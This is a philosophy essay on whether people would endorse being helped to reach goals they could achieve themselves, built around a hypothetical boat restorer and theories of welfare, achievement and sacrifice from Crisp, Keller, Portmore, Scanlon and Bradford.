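# Whether people would endorse being helped to achieve goals they could have reached themselves

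## The question, the kinds of help and the kinds of approval

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and part of the disagreement concerns help. Sometimes a person is working toward a goal she would reach unaided when someone else steps in and brings it about. She gets what she wanted sooner and with less trouble. It is an open question whether she has also lost something, and whether she would approve of the help.

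In a hypothetical case, a woman named Mara is restoring an old wooden boat in her shed. She works on it most evenings, has the skill to finish it, and will launch it in two years without help. One night a wealthy benefactor brings in a crew that finishes the boat by morning. The boat is exactly as sound as if she had finished it herself, it cost her nothing, and the benefactor wants nothing in return. No real crew works that fast, but the speed keeps other complications out of the example.

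It matters that Mara could have finished the boat herself. If she could not, the choice would lie between a boat and no boat, and anyone who regretted that she had not done the work would have to weigh that regret against the whole value of the boat. As things are, there is a boat either way. The help brings speed and ease: two more summers of sailing and several hundred free evenings. That may be worth a great deal. If Mara is eighty, two summers could be most of the sailing she has left, and a younger Mara could start on another boat. Still, the benefactor cannot say that she owes him a result otherwise out of her reach. (Real helpers seldom know that someone would have succeeded without them. In Mara's case it is simply part of the story.)

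For some goals, nobody minds who achieves them. *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay about the help a vastly more capable AI might give humans, includes an imagined dialogue in which one speaker would not care who cured cancer as long as someone did. He does care whether he earns a million dollars or is given it. Mara's boat could be like either case, and much of the disagreement is about what determines which one it is like.

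### How help comes, and what it supplies

Yudkowsky describes help as another agent steering a person's future in roughly the direction she is already steering it. The benefactor helps Mara in this sense as long as he finishes the boat she had in mind. If he had turned her sloop into a houseboat, he would have been using her timber to carry out his own plan.

Mara might request the help. The benefactor might offer it and let her accept or refuse. He might impose it openly, sending in the crew without asking her, or after she has refused, and then telling her. Or he might help in secret, which he would have to do gradually because work on a whole boat is hard to hide. While Mara is at work, he could free a seized bolt and correct a plank that she cut badly, and he could pay the timber merchant to charge her half price. She would launch after one year, believing that she had done it all herself.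 Help without the recipient's agreement is imposed help, whether it is open or secret.

The kind of help the benefactor gives can also vary. He can give Mara money for timber, or he can give her tools, such as a bandsaw. He can give her information, such as the original drawings or a warning that the sternpost is rotten under its paint. He can provide skill by teaching her to fit a plank or by sending a shipwright to fit it for her, though only the lessons leave the planking to her. Or he can give her the finished boat. If a woman bought her chisels with a birthday cheque, few people would deny that she restored her own boat, but many would deny it if she woke up to find the boat done. What he supplies varies independently of how far she agrees to it, since he can press money on her against her will and she can ask for the finished boat.

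Yudkowsky sees two dangers in help from the strong to the weak. Help can be so powerful that the outcome a person wants no longer depends on her choices. It can also be so reliable, or seem so, that she stops using her own strength; his example is children whose parents have put a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. Reliable help can affect Mara before any of it arrives. If she knows the benefactor will finish whatever she leaves undone, she may put down her plane in November and not pick it up again.

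### What the help might remove

She might lose the pleasure of making progress each evening and the pride of finishing. She might also lose the achievement of having restored the boat herself, and some control over her own affairs, including what happens to her boat in her shed.

Help can take away some of these and leave others. If Mara asks for the finished boat, she keeps control but gives up the rest of the work and whatever pleasure it would have brought. The secret helper leaves her pleasure intact and may add to it, since the work goes better than she expected. But part of what she believes about her own achievement is false, and he has been making decisions about her boat without her knowledge. A benefactor who swaps her hand tools for electric ones over her protests overrides her choice of how to work, but she is still the one who restores the boat.

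The feeling of achievement is distinct from achievement itself, though the two are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker describes an amateur sleuth who spends the last five years of her life investigating a child's disappearance. She dies wrongly believing that she has solved it, so she has had the pleasures of success without achieving her goal. Hooker also mentions the reverse, a person who achieves something significant and never finds out.

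In both of those cases someone doesn't know all the facts, but *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* (Portmore, 2007) describes one in which everybody does. A man founds a company to get rich, the company goes bankrupt, and then an uncle dies and leaves him millions. He has the riches he was striving for, but as a windfall. Portmore holds that someone has a goal, rather than a mere desire, when they intend to bring something about through their own efforts, and that they achieve it only if it comes about at least partly through those efforts.

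On the morning after the crew's visit, Mara is something like the heir, though she had done part of the work and he had earned none of his money. After a year of secret help, she is closer to the sleuth, because she is mistaken about what she did. But unlike the sleuth, whose case was never solved, she has a boat that floats.

### Three families of theory

Whether any of these losses is a loss of welfare depends on what welfare is. Heathwood (2010), in *Welfare*, takes this to be a question about what is good in itself for the person whose life it is. He distinguishes it from questions about what tends to cause a good life, such as exercise or friends, what makes the world better, and what makes a person morally admirable. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted the answers into three kinds. This division has become standard, though Heathwood counts six approaches and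 reports no consensus on any of them.

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, a pleasure counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. A hedonist would weigh Mara's two extra summers afloat against the evenings of work she would have enjoyed, after subtracting those she would have spent cold, bored or frustrated. Any dismay she felt at finding the shed full of other people's work would also count against the help. A hedonist who follows John Stuart Mill, for whom some pleasures are better than others by nature, could rank the pleasure of skilled work above that of lying on deck. But for all hedonists, who did the work matters only if it affects how somebody feels. If the secret helper leaves Mara as proud and contented as she would have been anyway, a hedonist would say she has lost nothing.

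Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes better the more she gets of what she prefers. As Heathwood explains, a preference is satisfied when the thing she wants comes about, whether or not she feels satisfied. So the theorist needs to know whether Mara wanted to have a restored boat or to restore one herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives a similar example of a would-be novelist who wants to write a great novel, not merely to have the experience of writing one. A machine that gave her only the experience would not fulfill her desire.

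Most preference theorists also count only what a person wants for its own sake. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, imagines someone who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. Likewise, if Mara meant to do the work herself only because she could not afford a boatyard, the benefactor has taken away nothing that she wanted for its own sake. Her wants may also conflict. On a wet evening with a split plank she would like the job to be over, but when she considers her life as a whole she wants to be someone who restored a boat. Parfit finds it more plausible to go by preferences about a life, or a large part of one, than to add up every passing want.

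Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, though their lists differ. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) gives accomplishment as a typical item. Hooker's list includes pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, but not the appreciation of beauty. To test a candidate, he imagines two lives as alike as possible, except that one contains more of it, and asks which is better for the person living it. In Mara's case, both lives would have the same boat, sailing and contentment, but she would do the work in only one of them.

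A list theorist then has to ask whether restoring a boat is a significant achievement. Hooker, following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, ranks extended and difficult achievements above narrow and easy ones, so two years of joinery would rank above an afternoon of painting. The theorist has to assess autonomy separately. For Hooker, a person is autonomous to the extent that she has important options and chooses among them by values she has thought about at least once. On some versions of the theory, then, the benefactor may have deprived Mara of something good even if she doesn't mind. Critics find that élitist. Some theorists compromise with a hybrid account, on which items on the list benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them.

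### Approval before, after and on better information

Whether Mara approves of help is a separate question from whether it benefits her. She might welcome the crew for the sake of her dying father, who wants to see the boat in the water. She might also resent help that did her good. To "endorse" such help is to approve of it, and there are at least three kinds of approval this could mean.

Prior endorsement is approval that Mara gives before she is helped, either by asking for help or by accepting an offer. It covers only what she agreed to. If she asked for timber and woke to find a finished boat, she had endorsed being given the timber but not the finished boat.

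Later endorsement is approval that Mara gives after the help has happened and she has lived with it for a while. If the help is secret, she cannot endorse it until she finds out about it. Being glad afterwards also doesn't prove that the help was for the best, as an argument from Parfit shows. Someone stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. He might never have regretted going to the party either. If the absence of regret showed which evening was better, each would have been better than the other, which is absurd. Parfit therefore also considers the preferences the person would have had if he had chosen differently, and how strong they would have been. So we need to compare Mara's pleasure in the boat this June with the pleasure she would have taken, two years later, in a boat she had built herself.

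Idealised endorsement is the approval Mara would give, for herself or on behalf of her actual self, if someone corrected her ignorance, errors and poor reasoning. Greaves and Lederman illustrate the need for correction with a man who wants to catch the seven o'clock train. He prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly believes he must, although he could leave at half past and would like the extra time at home. Similarly, Mara might turn the crew away because she thinks they will patch the hull with plywood, but let them in if she learned that they use oak. Philosophers disagree about how much correction to allow and what sort of preferences would result. Idealised endorsement differs from a good guess at what she would have said if asked, because a benefactor who knew her well might correctly predict that she would refuse because of the plywood.

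The three can conflict. Mara may refuse in March and be grateful in June, while a better-informed Mara would have gone on refusing.

### Four views

On the result view, the help can reduce Mara's welfare only through its effects on outcomes and feelings. Keller (2004) describes a closely related "Instrumental View", on which achieving a goal is in a person's interests if and only if the thing achieved would have been good for her for independent reasons. On the achievement view, which Portmore defends in one form, achieving her goal can add to Mara's welfare beyond the value of the boat and of the activity that led to it. On the preference view, doing it herself matters to her welfare to the extent that she wants that for its own sake.

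The remaining view comes from the debate on paternalism. Definitions differ, but paternalism is roughly substituting your own judgement or action for another person's, in a matter that is hers, because you think yours is better. On this view, imposed help is objectionable because it takes over what was Mara's to decide, even if it leaves her no worse off. This view is compatible with any of the other three because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. For example, a hedonist may think that the benefactor did Mara nothing but good and also that he should have stayed out of her shed.

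## The view that only the result and how it feels matter

The benefactor could tell Mara that he has taken nothing she can't get back. She has the boat, two extra summers to use it, and her evenings free, and she can find whatever she enjoyed about the work in another project. On the result view, this defence succeeds if the gains outweigh the losses, because there are no other losses to count.

*Welfare and the Achievement of Goals* (Keller, 2004) argues that reaching even a crazy goal makes a life better in one respect. Keller is arguing against the Instrumental View, which holds that achieving a goal is good only as a means to something that is good for other reasons. Portmore, who also opposes this view, offers a way to work out how much those other goods contribute. The thing achieved counts for as much as it would have if the person had received it as a windfall, and the process counts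 for as much as it would have if it had led to nothing.

To apply this to Mara, we would value the boat as if an uncle had left it to her, and the two years of joinery as if a shed fire had destroyed the boat the night before the launch. On the Instrumental View, these two amounts, plus the pride she would have felt at the launch, are all that finishing the boat could add to her life. On the achievement view, finishing it would have some further value for her.

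The Instrumental View leaves open which things are good for other reasons. For example, someone could hold it and also think that developing a skill is good in itself. That person would regret that Mara missed the practice, but wouldn't care who finished the boat.

### What a hedonist counts

For a hedonist, the only other ground is pleasure. Heathwood explains that, for hedonists, knowledge, friendship and freedom are good because they make us happy, and are worthless to the rare person who gets no pleasure from them. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, treats accomplishment the same way. Writing a great novel involves experiences that people tend to enjoy, including contemplating having written it. Kraut (2024) counts more experiences than pleasure as good, but he also puts the value in how things feel. He thinks it would be better to say that a sense of accomplishment makes a life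 go well than to say that accomplishment does.

So a hedonist needs to know how much Mara enjoyed the work. In Crisp's account, a person enjoys an experience if she wants it while she is having it, and wants it because of how it feels. An artist who finds creative work acutely stressful, but wants the experience because she believes it is valuable, does not enjoy it by this definition. If Mara spends an evening with numb fingers, telling herself that this is what real boatbuilding is like, that evening may not count as enjoyment either.

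When Mara is helped, she therefore does lose some satisfaction in making progress, but she can usually make up for it by working on something else, though it may have to be something similar. Crisp imagines a woman who, having just read *Pride and Prejudice*, says that no amount of ice-cold lemonade could make up for the loss of what she enjoyed in it, such as its wit and its syntax. He thinks a hedonist can accept her ranking. If Mara knows both pleasures well and ranks fitting a plank above any amount of lying on deck, more lying on deck won't make up for losing the chance to fit one, and she will need another plank to fit.

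### Mara's accounts

Crisp suggests measuring an experience by how strongly the person prefers it to having no experience at all, which gives the scale a zero. Suppose we could score Mara's two years this way, using invented numbers. Without help, she works on the boat for 400 evenings, worth an average of 3 points each, including the cold and frustrating ones. Her pride in finishing it adds 150, for a total of 1,350.

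With help, she sails on sixty days over the two summers, and each day is 5 points better than it would otherwise have been, which adds 300. If she spends the 400 evenings watching television, at 2 points each, her total is 1,100, and the benefactor has made her worse off. If she starts another boat instead, she gets the same 1,200 from her evenings and the same pride when she launches it, plus the 300 from sailing, for a total of 1,650.

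Hedonists don't have to approve of all help. Whether they should approve of Mara's depends almost entirely on what she does with the evenings it frees. If she has more projects than time, she can have the early result and still get the satisfactions of effort from another project. A forty-year-old with plans for six boats and time for five could get to the sixth. This freed-time argument is the best one a hedonist can make for the benefactor. It is weaker if this was the only boat Mara wanted to restore.

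The figures leave out any dismay at what the crew did. A benefactor could mostly avoid causing that dismay by asking first. Real figures would also be hard to collect. Crisp notes that repeatedly asking people how they feel may interrupt activities they are enjoying. A survey could therefore spoil the evenings when the work was going best.

### Reasons for not valuing effort in itself

Economists usually treat effort as a cost, something a person puts up with to get a wage or a product. If that is right, getting the same result for less work is simply a gain. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2016), in *Internal Motivation, Instrumental Motivation and Eudaimonia*, describe policies that fit this view, such as pizza parties for students who do well, commissions for car salespeople, and bonuses for doctors who are good but efficient. They accept that much human activity is instrumental, but they cite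 Aristotle for a different relation between means and ends.

Nobody pays Mara for the work. She may be putting up with it because she wants a boat, in which case the crew has spared her two years of it. But people who spend their free evenings on a job often like it. The economist's convention of counting all her effort as a cost assumes that she doesn't, so it can't show that she has lost nothing.

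For some goals, it seems not to matter who succeeds. If a researcher had spent years looking for a cure and another laboratory found it first, we would think badly of her for wishing it hadn't. Crisp argues for a similar conclusion more generally. Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, hold that it matters what happens, not who brings it about. He thinks they should be equally wary of giving weight to who brings things about in a theory of well-being.

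Crisp also warned that giving accomplishment a significant role in well-being lets in a "Trojan Horse" that would threaten welfarism, the claim that well-being is the only value, and then consequentialism itself. *Achievement, welfare and consequentialism* (2001) argues that his arguments do not support this conclusion.

The cure is an awkward example for the result view. The researcher should be glad because the cure helps patients, and their benefit is so much larger than hers that we hardly notice whether her own life has gone a little worse. Mara's boat brings no such benefit to others, so if she loses something by being beaten to it, the loss is easier to see.

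Crisp also doubts that achievements look so important from far enough away. Writing *War and Peace* is not much compared with creating the universe, and Einstein's physics might not seem so valuable if we were all about as clever as he was. One could reply that an achievement should be judged relative to the abilities of the person, so a crew's ability to do the job in a night doesn't make Mara's two years less impressive. Crisp asks why, in that case, we think Mozart's achievements are so much greater than those of a mouse that excelled as much by mouse standards. He thinks enjoyment avoids this problem because we can tell whether we enjoy something without comparing ourselves with anyone.

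### Explaining the esteem for effort

Many people still feel that a thing is worth more to them if they worked for it. Defenders of the result view need to explain this feeling without granting that it is correct. Crisp's explanation is that hunter-gatherers probably rewarded those who achieved more with a larger share of the goods, and with esteem and status. We form our values from an early age in the light of other people's attitudes, so esteem for achievement could have been passed on even after people stopped living by hunting and gathering.

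He returned to the idea in *Reasons and the Good* (2006), asking whether valuing accomplishment might be "a kind of collective bad faith". He conceded that the evolutionary story does not by itself debunk the value of accomplishment. Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, objects that the same kind of story applies equally to pleasure. Early humans who felt pleasure and pain strongly would have been more likely to do what helped them survive, and societies that valued pleasure would also have had an advantage. If such an origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it should also cast doubt on the value of pleasure, which is the only one hedonists want to keep.

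Crisp's earlier paper may answer Fletcher's objection. He says that all human beings have sought pleasure, while some cultures seem to have done without the individuality that accomplishment involves, so pleasure's status as a value seems to depend less on what other people think. But we would expect a motive that evolution gave us to be universal, so it is hard to see how the universal pursuit of pleasure could answer the objection.

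Another explanation, which doesn't depend on claims about prehistory, is that esteem for effort is a useful instinct. Hedonists have long recognised that people often enjoy their lives more when they aim at other things for their own sake than when they aim at enjoyment. Philosophers call this the paradox of hedonism. Crisp compares caring about accomplishment to following a rule against lying, which a consequentialist can value because it tends to have good results.

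An instinct like that would have served Mara well until now, since most people who avoid the effort of restoring a boat end up with neither the boat nor the fun of building it. It might mislead her on the one night when a crew is on its way. This seems a better argument than the evolutionary one because it explains why a sensible person would care about effort, and why she might still care in the rare case where the usual reason is absent. But it shows only that the feeling could exist even if effort had no value of its own.

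Some of the esteem may also come from people's wish to justify effort they have already made. Someone who has given ten years to a project doesn't want to hear that she could have had the result without the work, so she decides that the ten years were the best part. Portmore holds that an achievement adds more to a person's welfare the more she has sacrificed for it. A sceptic will suspect that people who agree with him are consoling themselves for what they gave up. Experiments on effort bear on how common such rationalisation is, but it could only explain how people feel about work they have already done. Most of Mara's work was still ahead of her, so if she was looking forward to it, she wasn't justifying past effort.

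For his last argument, Crisp describes a woman who writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and lives autonomously, perhaps from duty, but takes no pleasure in any of it. He doubts that her life is of any value to her, as it should be if accomplishment were good for people in itself. Heathwood's example points the other way. A woman who cares little about pleasure wants to climb all the tallest peaks in the world, and her life plausibly goes well to the extent that she climbs them. Unlike the novelist, she wants something for herself, so the benefit may come from getting what she wants, and climbing may do nothing for someone who doesn't care to. The example is a problem for hedonists even if that explanation is right.

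### Help that Mara never discovers

Suppose the benefactor keeps his help with the bolt, the plank and the timber secret, and Mara launches after a year believing she did it all herself. More of her evenings in the shed went well than would have without his help, and she is as proud as she would be if she had done it alone. The hedonist must say that the deception has not harmed her, and that she is probably better off for the extra summer.

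Some philosophers who aren't hedonists have to agree. Kraut's "strong experientialism" is the view that everything good for a person is an experience, and that an illusory experience is not worse in itself for being illusory. As Theunissen spells out, this implies that it makes no difference to the quality of your life whether your friends actually care for you, or whether anyone reads the work you spent your best years on, unless it changes what you experience. By that standard, Mara's sense of accomplishment is as good for her as it would be if it were accurate.

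In practice a hedonist could object to the scheme, but only because it might lead to unhappiness later. The timber merchant might reveal it. Mara would also overestimate her skill, and might buy a hull that was beyond her or trust her own repairs in a gale. If we stipulate that no unhappiness follows, the hedonist has no objection left.

Many people will think Mara has still missed something. Hedonists can reply, as Heathwood reports, that what you don't know can't hurt you, and that our intuitions may be distorted because we know how upset a person would be if she found out. Being upset would make her life worse. The philosopher Thomas Nagel objects that hedonists can't explain why the discovery should upset her. If she lost nothing, she seems to have nothing to be upset about.

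A hedonist could answer that Mara would be upset at the deceit, which may wrong her without making her life go worse. We can test this with a case in which nobody wrongs her. Suppose the merchant undercharged her by mistake, a cold snap freed the bolt, and the badly cut plank swelled until it fitted. Her belief that she owed the boat entirely to her own work would be just as false. She would probably mind less when she found out. If she minded at all, the hedonist would have to attribute this to the useful instinct and say that she was upset about a loss that never occurred.

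Crisp admits that most of us recoil from the hedonist's verdict on the extreme version of the case, Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives people the experiences of a life they aren't living. He claims only to have shown that hedonism is a reasonable view. Mara's case is milder because she did most of the work, and some readers may be able to accept the hedonist's verdict on it.

### A helper who finishes everything

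The freed-time argument works only if Mara has something to do with the time. If she buys a second hull and the crew finishes that overnight too, and she plans a garden and wakes to find it in bloom, she can no longer reach the invented figure of 1,650 by starting something new. She is back at 1,100, less than she would have had without the benefactor.

A hedonist can therefore object to this benefactor without valuing achievement for its own sake. The benefactor is giving her boats she has little use for and taking away evenings she would have enjoyed, so he should stop, or finish only the jobs she is sick of.

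The hedonist can add that many enjoyable activities, such as an afternoon's sailing or a conversation with her father, have no finished product for him to deliver to Mara. She could also go on planing wood for fun, as people knit jumpers they could easily buy. But the paradox of hedonism makes this harder. If she enjoys the work largely because she cares about getting the boat finished, she may not enjoy it when she knows the boat will be finished whatever she does.

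A hedonist would have to consider other remedies as good as stopping, if they left her feeling just as good. The benefactor could hide his help, so that Mara feels she is making progress on every project and never learns how little of it is her own doing. Or, if he were powerful enough, he could change what she enjoys.

Crisp considers a version of the second remedy in a thought experiment about a soul choosing its next life. An angel offers it either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, or the life of an oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes but has only mild pleasures, like those of floating very drunk in a warm bath. Crisp thinks a hedonist can still choose Haydn, because of the quality of what Haydn enjoys. But suppose the angel can alter the soul's desires, so that it wants the oyster's pleasures intensely and goes on wanting them as an oyster.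 Then, Crisp says, the hedonist must "bite the bullet" and accept that the oyster's life could be better for the soul. He suggests that we resist this partly because we judge by our own strong preference for a life like Haydn's. By the same reasoning, if the benefactor made Mara love idleness as much as she now loves joinery, he could finish her boats for the rest of her life without harming her.

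## The view that reaching a goal oneself is part of welfare

In 1778, during a quarrel with theologians, the German playwright and critic Gotthold Ephraim Lessing imagined God offering him either all truth, held in his right hand, or only the drive to search for it, held in his left, on condition that he would always make mistakes. Lessing wrote that he would humbly take the left hand, since pure truth was for God alone.

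Lessing chooses the activity without its result, which is extreme because he gives up success as well as ease. Mara would make the same choice if she chose to work every evening on a boat that would never float. Someone who agreed with Lessing would object to the benefactor's crew, but might welcome a fire in the shed because it would let Mara start again.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine in which a person might feel that she was writing a great novel, though she would not be writing and no novel would exist. He thought we would refuse to plug in, partly because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them, a reason that hedonists can't accept.

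But we might refuse the machine only because we want the novel to exist. So Nozick also imagined a result machine, which produces in the world whatever result its user would have produced. The novel would then exist and real people would read it, but he thought this still wouldn't satisfy us. The benefactor's crew does what a result machine would do for Mara. By morning, everything she would have made is in the shed, and the only difference is that she didn't make it herself.

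If Mara would turn down both the result machine and Lessing's left hand, she wants the boat to exist and to be the result of her work. The achievement view counts this combination as good for her, but her refusals don't prove that it is. She might distrust machines, or be picturing a lifetime of pressing the button with nothing left to do, which a hedonist would also advise against. An argument about ordinary lives would be better.

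### The thought "I did it"

Two of Mara's neighbours illustrate the kind of judgement Keller relies on. Each man spends three years of happy weekends covering his garage with a mosaic of bottle caps that nobody else wants to look at. The first man finishes. The second presses in his last cap and thinks he has finished too, but the back wall came away in the rain that morning. He moves abroad the next day and never finds out.

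If the first man's life went slightly better, hedonism can't explain why, because the two men feel the same. As Hooker argues, people can tell by introspection that they are pleased, but not that they have succeeded. On Portmore's division, the mosaic contributes nothing to either life because it has no value, and the process contributes equally to both, so any remaining difference must come from achieving the goal.

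Keller defends what he calls the Unrestricted View, which holds that achieving a goal adds to a person's welfare in itself, even if the goal is irrational or self-destructive. He agrees that someone whose goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel is better off failing, because success would benefit them in one respect but harm them far more in others. The main difference between the gravel and bottle-cap examples is how much harm comes with success, though the view sounds less plausible for gravel.

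Both neighbours think "I did it" and enjoy the thought equally, but only the first is right. Kauppinen (2016), in *Pride, Achievement, and Purpose*, gives a similar analysis of pride. A proud person believes, roughly, that promoting or protecting some good required something challenging, and that she did it. Her pride is warranted only if that belief is true. A hedonist counts the pride whether or not it is warranted. For Keller, it has to be true that she did it. Mara thinks she did it all, but she is wrong about the bolt, the plank and the price of the timber, so her pride can't make up for what the secret helper takes from her.

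She did most of it, though, and Keller's view allows for that. If two people contribute to a scientific breakthrough, the one who contributes more gains more. He measures the gain by productive effort, meaning effort that helped bring the goal about, so someone who completes a marathon on one leg gains more than someone who completes it on two.

### Effort or sacrifice

Portmore agrees that the benefit depends on what a person has put into a goal, but he does not agree that effort is the right measure. He imagines three men who want something equally badly, each with good reason to think he can get it only by pressing a button on his TV remote. Abe has to press once, Bert has to keep pressing for an hour a day for a year, and Carl has to do the same as Bert with a button that is twice as stiff and gives him twice as many minor aches. None of them needs any skill, yet Carl seems to have the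 most to gain from success, and Abe seems to gain hardly anything beyond what he would get from a windfall.

This fits Keller's view, but effort can be pointless. Portmore imagines choosing between reading the complete works of Hemingway and those of Tolstoy. The two are equally long and equally rewarding, but Hemingway's come in more volumes and would take more trips to the library. If effort counted in itself, the extra trips would be a reason to choose Hemingway. Keller accepts the general implication that, in the relevant respect, a person's life goes best when she has goals that she will achieve and that require the greatest possible effort from her. On that basis, a benefactor who wanted to increase Mara's achievement would keep the crew away and blunt her chisels. This would benefit her as long as she still finished the boat and enjoyed the evenings as much.

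Portmore thinks it can be reasonable to climb Everest without bottled oxygen or build a cabin without power tools, because people enjoy a challenge and it may develop their abilities. A goal may also be worth more because it is difficult, meaning that it takes great skill, strength, stamina or ingenuity. He sees no point in adding up simple sums by hand when there is a calculator in the shop, since that takes more effort without being more difficult in this sense. Using blunt chisels would likewise mostly add effort rather than this kind of difficulty.

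He proposes to count sacrifice instead. A person makes a sacrifice when she knowingly does something worse for her than another option to make something she wants more likely. Two Olympic athletes, Fred and Greg, train equally hard and spend equally long away from home. Fred is a loner and would rather train than do anything else. Greg dislikes training and misses his family. If neither wins a medal, Fred has lost nothing by trying, but Greg has sacrificed years for nothing. Greg therefore has more to gain from winning.

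This rests on a more general principle, the Not-for-Naught View, which holds that it is good in itself for a person that her sacrifices were not in vain. Success can make up for a sacrifice, but it never leaves her better off than if she had not had to make one. So nobody has a reason to seek out sacrifices, and blunting Mara's chisels does not benefit her.

This principle also helps explain the case of the researcher who spends years looking for a cure and is beaten to it by another laboratory. Portmore describes a Dr Smith who neglects her family for decades, discovers a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and has a heart attack on her way to publish it. A stranger who finds her destroys her records, and when she dies a few days later the cure is lost. Her goal was to cure people, so her sacrifices were in vain even though she made the discovery. The beaten researcher sees people cured, but her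 sacrifices did nothing to cure them. On this account she has also lost something, though she can know that and still be glad for the patients.

### Help on the first night, halfway and on the last night

Keller and Portmore would disagree about when a crew does Mara the most harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the boat takes 400 evenings to build, and that each leaves her slightly worse off, by one point of welfare, than if she had spent it with her father. A crew that comes partway through can build on her work or strip it out and start again.

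| When the crew comes | Productive evenings | Points sacrificed | Points sacrificed in vain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Before she begins | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway, building on her work | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Halfway, starting again | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Before the last evening, adding a coat of varnish | 399 | 399 | 0 |
| Before the last evening, starting again | 0 | 399 | 399 |

If only productive effort counts, the crew that comes before Mara begins does as much damage as the crew that rips out 399 evenings of her work. That seems wrong, because only the second crew wastes anything. The last column reflects this difference, but it also implies that the first crew does no damage at all. So a defender of the achievement view who thinks that Mara loses something on the first night must count something besides sacrifice.

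The zeros for the crews that build on her work may be too generous. Portmore judges whether a sacrifice was worthwhile by asking whether the person would have thought so if she had known from the start what the outcome would be and how much her sacrifice would contribute to it. If Mara had known that a crew was coming anyway and could do the whole job in a night, she might have spent those 399 evenings with her father, since her work only saved the crew a few hours. In that case the harm comes from the crew's readiness to do the whole job and has little to do with the varnish. But if she wanted to plank the hull with her own hands, she might say that the evenings were worth it regardless.

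The figures for the crews that start again may be too harsh, because a sacrifice can pay off in a way nobody planned. Portmore compares two men who each have ten miserable years in a first marriage and ten happy years in a second. Hal's second marriage works largely because of what he learned from the first, while Ian learned nothing useful from his. Portmore thinks Hal's life went better, although their bad years were equally bad. Likewise, if a crew discards Mara's first year of work but she applies its lessons on another boat, the year was not wasted.

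If Mara is like Fred and would rather be in the shed than anywhere else, both sacrifice columns contain only zeros, so by this measure she loses nothing when someone takes the work away. Portmore says only that Greg gains more than Fred from a medal. Fred may still gain something, but that gain has to come from something other than sacrifice, such as how difficult it is to win a medal. Sacrifice explains well why a reluctant worker would be upset to see her work thrown out, but it doesn't explain why an enthusiast would want to keep the crew away in the first place.

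The benefactor can use the freed-time argument here too. If Mara spends the 400 evenings on a second boat, she can make up the productive effort she lost on the first. The achievement view and hedonism lead to different advice only when the helper finishes everything. A hedonist could tell him to hide his help or to change what Mara enjoys. Neither would restore her achievements, because she would still be wrong to think "I did it" if the help were hidden, and she wouldn't achieve anything by learning to love idleness. On the achievement view, he would have to leave some of her goals alone.

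### Aims worth having

Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, defends a more restricted view than Keller's, that success in a person's rational aims makes her life better. He counts an aim as rational if she actually has it and there is no good reason to revise or abandon it. No one could attempt every worthwhile thing, so a large part of life consists in choosing among them. Mara could have taken up the cello, but once she has chosen the boat, it is success with the boat that makes her life better.

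One of his examples shows how much it matters whether what a person wants is also an aim. A man wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition, and it does. Normally this does not benefit him. But if he is an astronomer who has devoted his life to a theory that the star's composition confirms, the same fact counts as a success in his life.

Some of the aims Scanlon has in mind involve more than bringing about certain results. A man may aim to be a good son, for example, without ever having decided to. A helper can do only part of what such an aim requires. The benefactor could hire a nurse for Mara's father, but Mara would still have to be a good daughter to him herself.

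For aims that do have a product, Scanlon gives some weight to who produced it. He considers a man who spends years building up a political movement and then joins its opponents. If both causes are worthwhile, Scanlon thinks that which one's success would benefit the man more depends on factors such as how much time and effort he gave to each and how much he contributed to its success. The same factors could apply to one project with two contributors. When the crew does half the work, Mara contributes less to the boat, even though the boat is just as good.

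Scanlon also thinks that an aim that was important to someone for a long time can still count toward her welfare after she gives it up. Suppose Mara lost hope ten years ago and left a half-restored hull in a barn. If the benefactor finds it and finishes it using the frames she made, her life may go better. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) describes a theory that implies otherwise. On that theory, a person benefits when she knowingly realises one of her current values through her own activity, and she benefits more the more important that value is to her. Mara would therefore not benefit if she no longer cared about the boat or never learned that it was afloat.

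The restriction to rational aims matters most for bad aims. A thief spends two years planning to steal Mara's boat and carries out the theft brilliantly. Keller's view covers immoral goals, so it implies that the theft makes the thief's life go better in one respect, apart from the boat he gains. Scanlon can deny this if the wrongness of theft is a good reason to abandon the aim.

Keller has a fair reply, based on Scanlon's own distinction between how well a life goes for the person living it and how admirable it is. The thief can gain something without it following that anyone should be pleased for him. Part of what is galling about a successful crime is that the criminal benefits from it. The reply doesn't settle the case of the bottle caps, where nobody was wronged and the only question is whether such a goal is worth achieving. Scanlon would have to answer that question, and it is hard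 to see how he could rule out this goal without ruling out many other people's hobbies.

### Difficulty, competence and human nature

None of this explains why Mara would lose anything if the crew came on the first night and she had another boat to restore, or why achieving things should be good for people. The most developed answer is in the philosopher Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). She holds that an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult, and it must competently cause the product. A process is difficult because of the effort it takes, and it causes the product competently when the person understands well enough how her activity is bringing the product about.

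Different kinds of help weaken different parts of this. Money for timber weakens none of them. A shipwright who fits the hardest planks makes the process less difficult for Mara. The secret helper does too, and he also weakens her competence, because some of her beliefs about how the boat was built are false. The crew that builds the boat before she begins removes the causal link altogether, because the process, though it may have been difficult, was someone else's.

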